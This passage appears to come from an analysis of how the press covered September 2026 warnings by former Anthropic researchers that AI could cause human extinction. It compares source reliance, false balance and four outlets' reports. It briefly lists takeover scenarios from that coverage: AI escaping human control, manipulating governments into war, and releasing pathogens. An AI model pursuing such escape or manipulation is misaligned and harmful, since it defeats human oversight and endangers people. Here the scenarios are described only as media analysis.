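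Vicsek and colleagues linked an article's sources to its tone. They recorded whether each article quoted people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers who were developing the product.

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
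| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

The difference is very large, but sources may not have caused all of it. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and a reporter covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer, so the subject influences both the sources and the tone. Journalists can also correct for a one-sided source. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still stressed the downsides, because the reporters added their own criticisms. The figure at the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

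In 2021 and 2022, coverage that relied on companies tended to be cheerful. By September 2026 the same reliance could produce frightening coverage, because some of the companies' own staff were frightened. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Coxon and Hubinger on the danger, and also reports that OpenAI had spent the week unveiling abilities so dramatic that its leaders openly spoke of the arrival of AGI. The boast and the warning both depend on the claim that the models are extraordinarily powerful, and a reporter who takes that claim from the company will pass on whichever conclusion the company's people draw from it.

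Some critics had noticed this before Coxon resigned. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), published in May, mocked Axios for "minuscule 'scoops'" about the industry after the site relayed an Anthropic warning about an "intelligence explosion". The criticism is a little harsh, since a leading AI company's expectations are news. But a reporter who depends on a few companies for scoops has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and may hesitate to ask what their predictions are based on.

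The studies therefore support the charge that journalists rely on company sources, but offer little evidence that they spread panic. "Company optimism" is too narrow a description, because companies now supply alarm as well. None of these content studies covers articles published after October 2024, and several stop before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the press panicked in September 2026.

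### What a reporter can check

A reporter who hears that an unreleased model is dangerous usually can't test it, but can interview more insiders instead, as Axios did when it talked to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI over several months. These interviews are good evidence of the mood inside the companies but weaker evidence about the models, because twenty employees may all be relying on what they heard about the same alarming test. A reporter would learn more from the test's written results, or from an outside evaluator who had seen them.

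Deadlines make warnings about AI harder to check. Coxon posted on 8 September, and The Next Web had published a report by 7:33 the next morning. In a few hours, a reporter can confirm that someone worked at Anthropic and quote his posts correctly, but can't investigate whether the company is reckless. The warnings are also frequent. A reporter at Fortune (2026) began an article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and added that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

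Journalists who try to be fair by giving opposing experts equal space can misrepresent the field. An article that gave 300 words each to Yampolskiy, who thinks doom is 99.99% likely, and LeCun, who dismisses the risk, would make researchers look split between near-certainty and unconcern. It would leave out the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance.

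Reporters can instead give each claim the weight its evidence deserves. This is harder for claims about extinction, because nobody has evidence that points clearly one way. But a warning usually contains several claims, and a reporter can treat them separately. Coxon said that people building AI are afraid of it, that two companies were behaving irresponsibly, and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Named colleagues confirmed that they were afraid. Coxon gave no documented instances of irresponsible behavior, and a reporter could have asked for some. The most a reporter can do with the forecast is explain the reasoning behind it and show how many experts agree.

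### Four reports of the September warnings

Axios, the Associated Press, Semafor and The Next Web all covered the September warnings, but presented them rather differently in their headlines and openings. Times in the table are for New York.

| Outlet | Published | Headline | People at the top of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 9 September, 6:04 am | "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" | Coxon, Hubinger and Marks |
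| Semafor | 9 September, 6:33 am | "AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'" | Coxon |
| The Next Web | 10 September, 5:24 pm | "AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it" | Coxon, his supporters and a Pentagon official |
| Associated Press | 14 September, 12:09 am | "New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate" | Amodei |

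Axios put the most frightening claim in its headline but attributed it. The Associated Press had the calmest headline and the only one that presented the matter as an old argument. It also had five more days to report the story, and by then Amodei had called for a slowdown, so there was more to cover than one resignation.

The Next Web gave its article a second title for search engines and social media, "The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley". The two titles suggest different disputes. In Constantin's opening paragraphs, scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI support the warning, and the opposition comes from outside Silicon Valley, from the Pentagon.

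Summaries lost some of what Coxon had said. According to the one-line description of *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), he warned that the AI industry has not taken in the "civilizational stakes", but he had said this only of OpenAI. The article's first paragraph is more accurate because it distinguishes between the two companies.

Axios reported in its first sentence that three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade", but the three gave different timescales. Coxon had said this decade, Hubinger the next ten years, and Marks the next few years. Further down, Axios told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark a few paragraphs earlier.

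More time did not prevent mistakes either. The Associated Press article says Coxon estimated a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, while Axios and The Next Web attribute an estimate of more than 10% to Hubinger. Coxon may have given a similar number somewhere, but the article seems to have attributed Hubinger's estimate to him. It also refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers", apparently including Coxon, though he had worked on pretraining. Readers might reasonably judge a warning differently if they thought the speaker's job was to find dangers.

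The Associated Press explained how AI might cause a catastrophe much better than Axios did. It distinguished AI that escapes human control from AI used by criminals or hostile states, and listed possible means: weapons, a lethal pathogen, manipulating governments into war, and disrupting food, energy or communications. Axios's main report said only that AI would soon be able to improve itself and would then become harder to predict or control. Axios explained how this could lead to catastrophe in a companion article. *Here's how AI could kill us all* described "two broad paths". Semafor began with why the companies were racing, and The Next Web began with who had responded.

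Even the Associated Press mostly listed dangers rather than explaining them. It reported that AI might use a pathogen, but not why a system would do so or how it would get past the people trying to stop it. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about those steps. Another Associated Press article, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), covered engineered disease, nuclear war and the paperclip thought experiment on 23 September, two weeks after Coxon's posts.

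The Associated Press wrote that "no one knows" how likely any of this was. It added that experts had no agreed estimate, and cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. This is accurate, and probably the most useful passage in either report for someone new to the subject. A sentence on what surveys of researchers had found would have made it more useful, since experts can disagree while most of their estimates still fall within a certain range.

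Axios couldn't check the warnings but took them seriously because insiders had seen unreleased models. Trusting people who are in a position to know is defensible, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a company's claim that an unreleased model was perfectly safe, and few reporters would print that claim without verifying it.

The Associated Press covered the companies' side well. It described Amodei's plan, Anthropic's account of blocking misuse and OpenAI's description of the July break-in. The later version on ABC7 added Altman's view that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Axios quoted Anthropic staff at length but printed no official reply from the company. The Next Web included Coxon's statement that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which at least alerted readers to the question of financial motives.

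Sceptics were less well represented. Axios gave them one sentence, saying that unnamed critics suspected the companies of hyping their products and seeking favourable rules, and answered them in the next. The Associated Press mentioned that President Trump played down the need to restrain AI, and that people had disabled some guardrails before the July break-ins. Neither report quoted an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, though LeCun and many others hold that view. In The Next Web's opening, the sceptic was a Pentagon official, whose employer has its own reasons for wanting AI development to continue.

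Sceptics' views appeared that week largely in opinion pieces. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept on the same day as the Associated Press report, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Marcus argued against the extinction forecasts in his own newsletter. Readers needed the opinion pieces to find the warning's best critics and the news reports to find the colleagues who confirmed that the fear was real.
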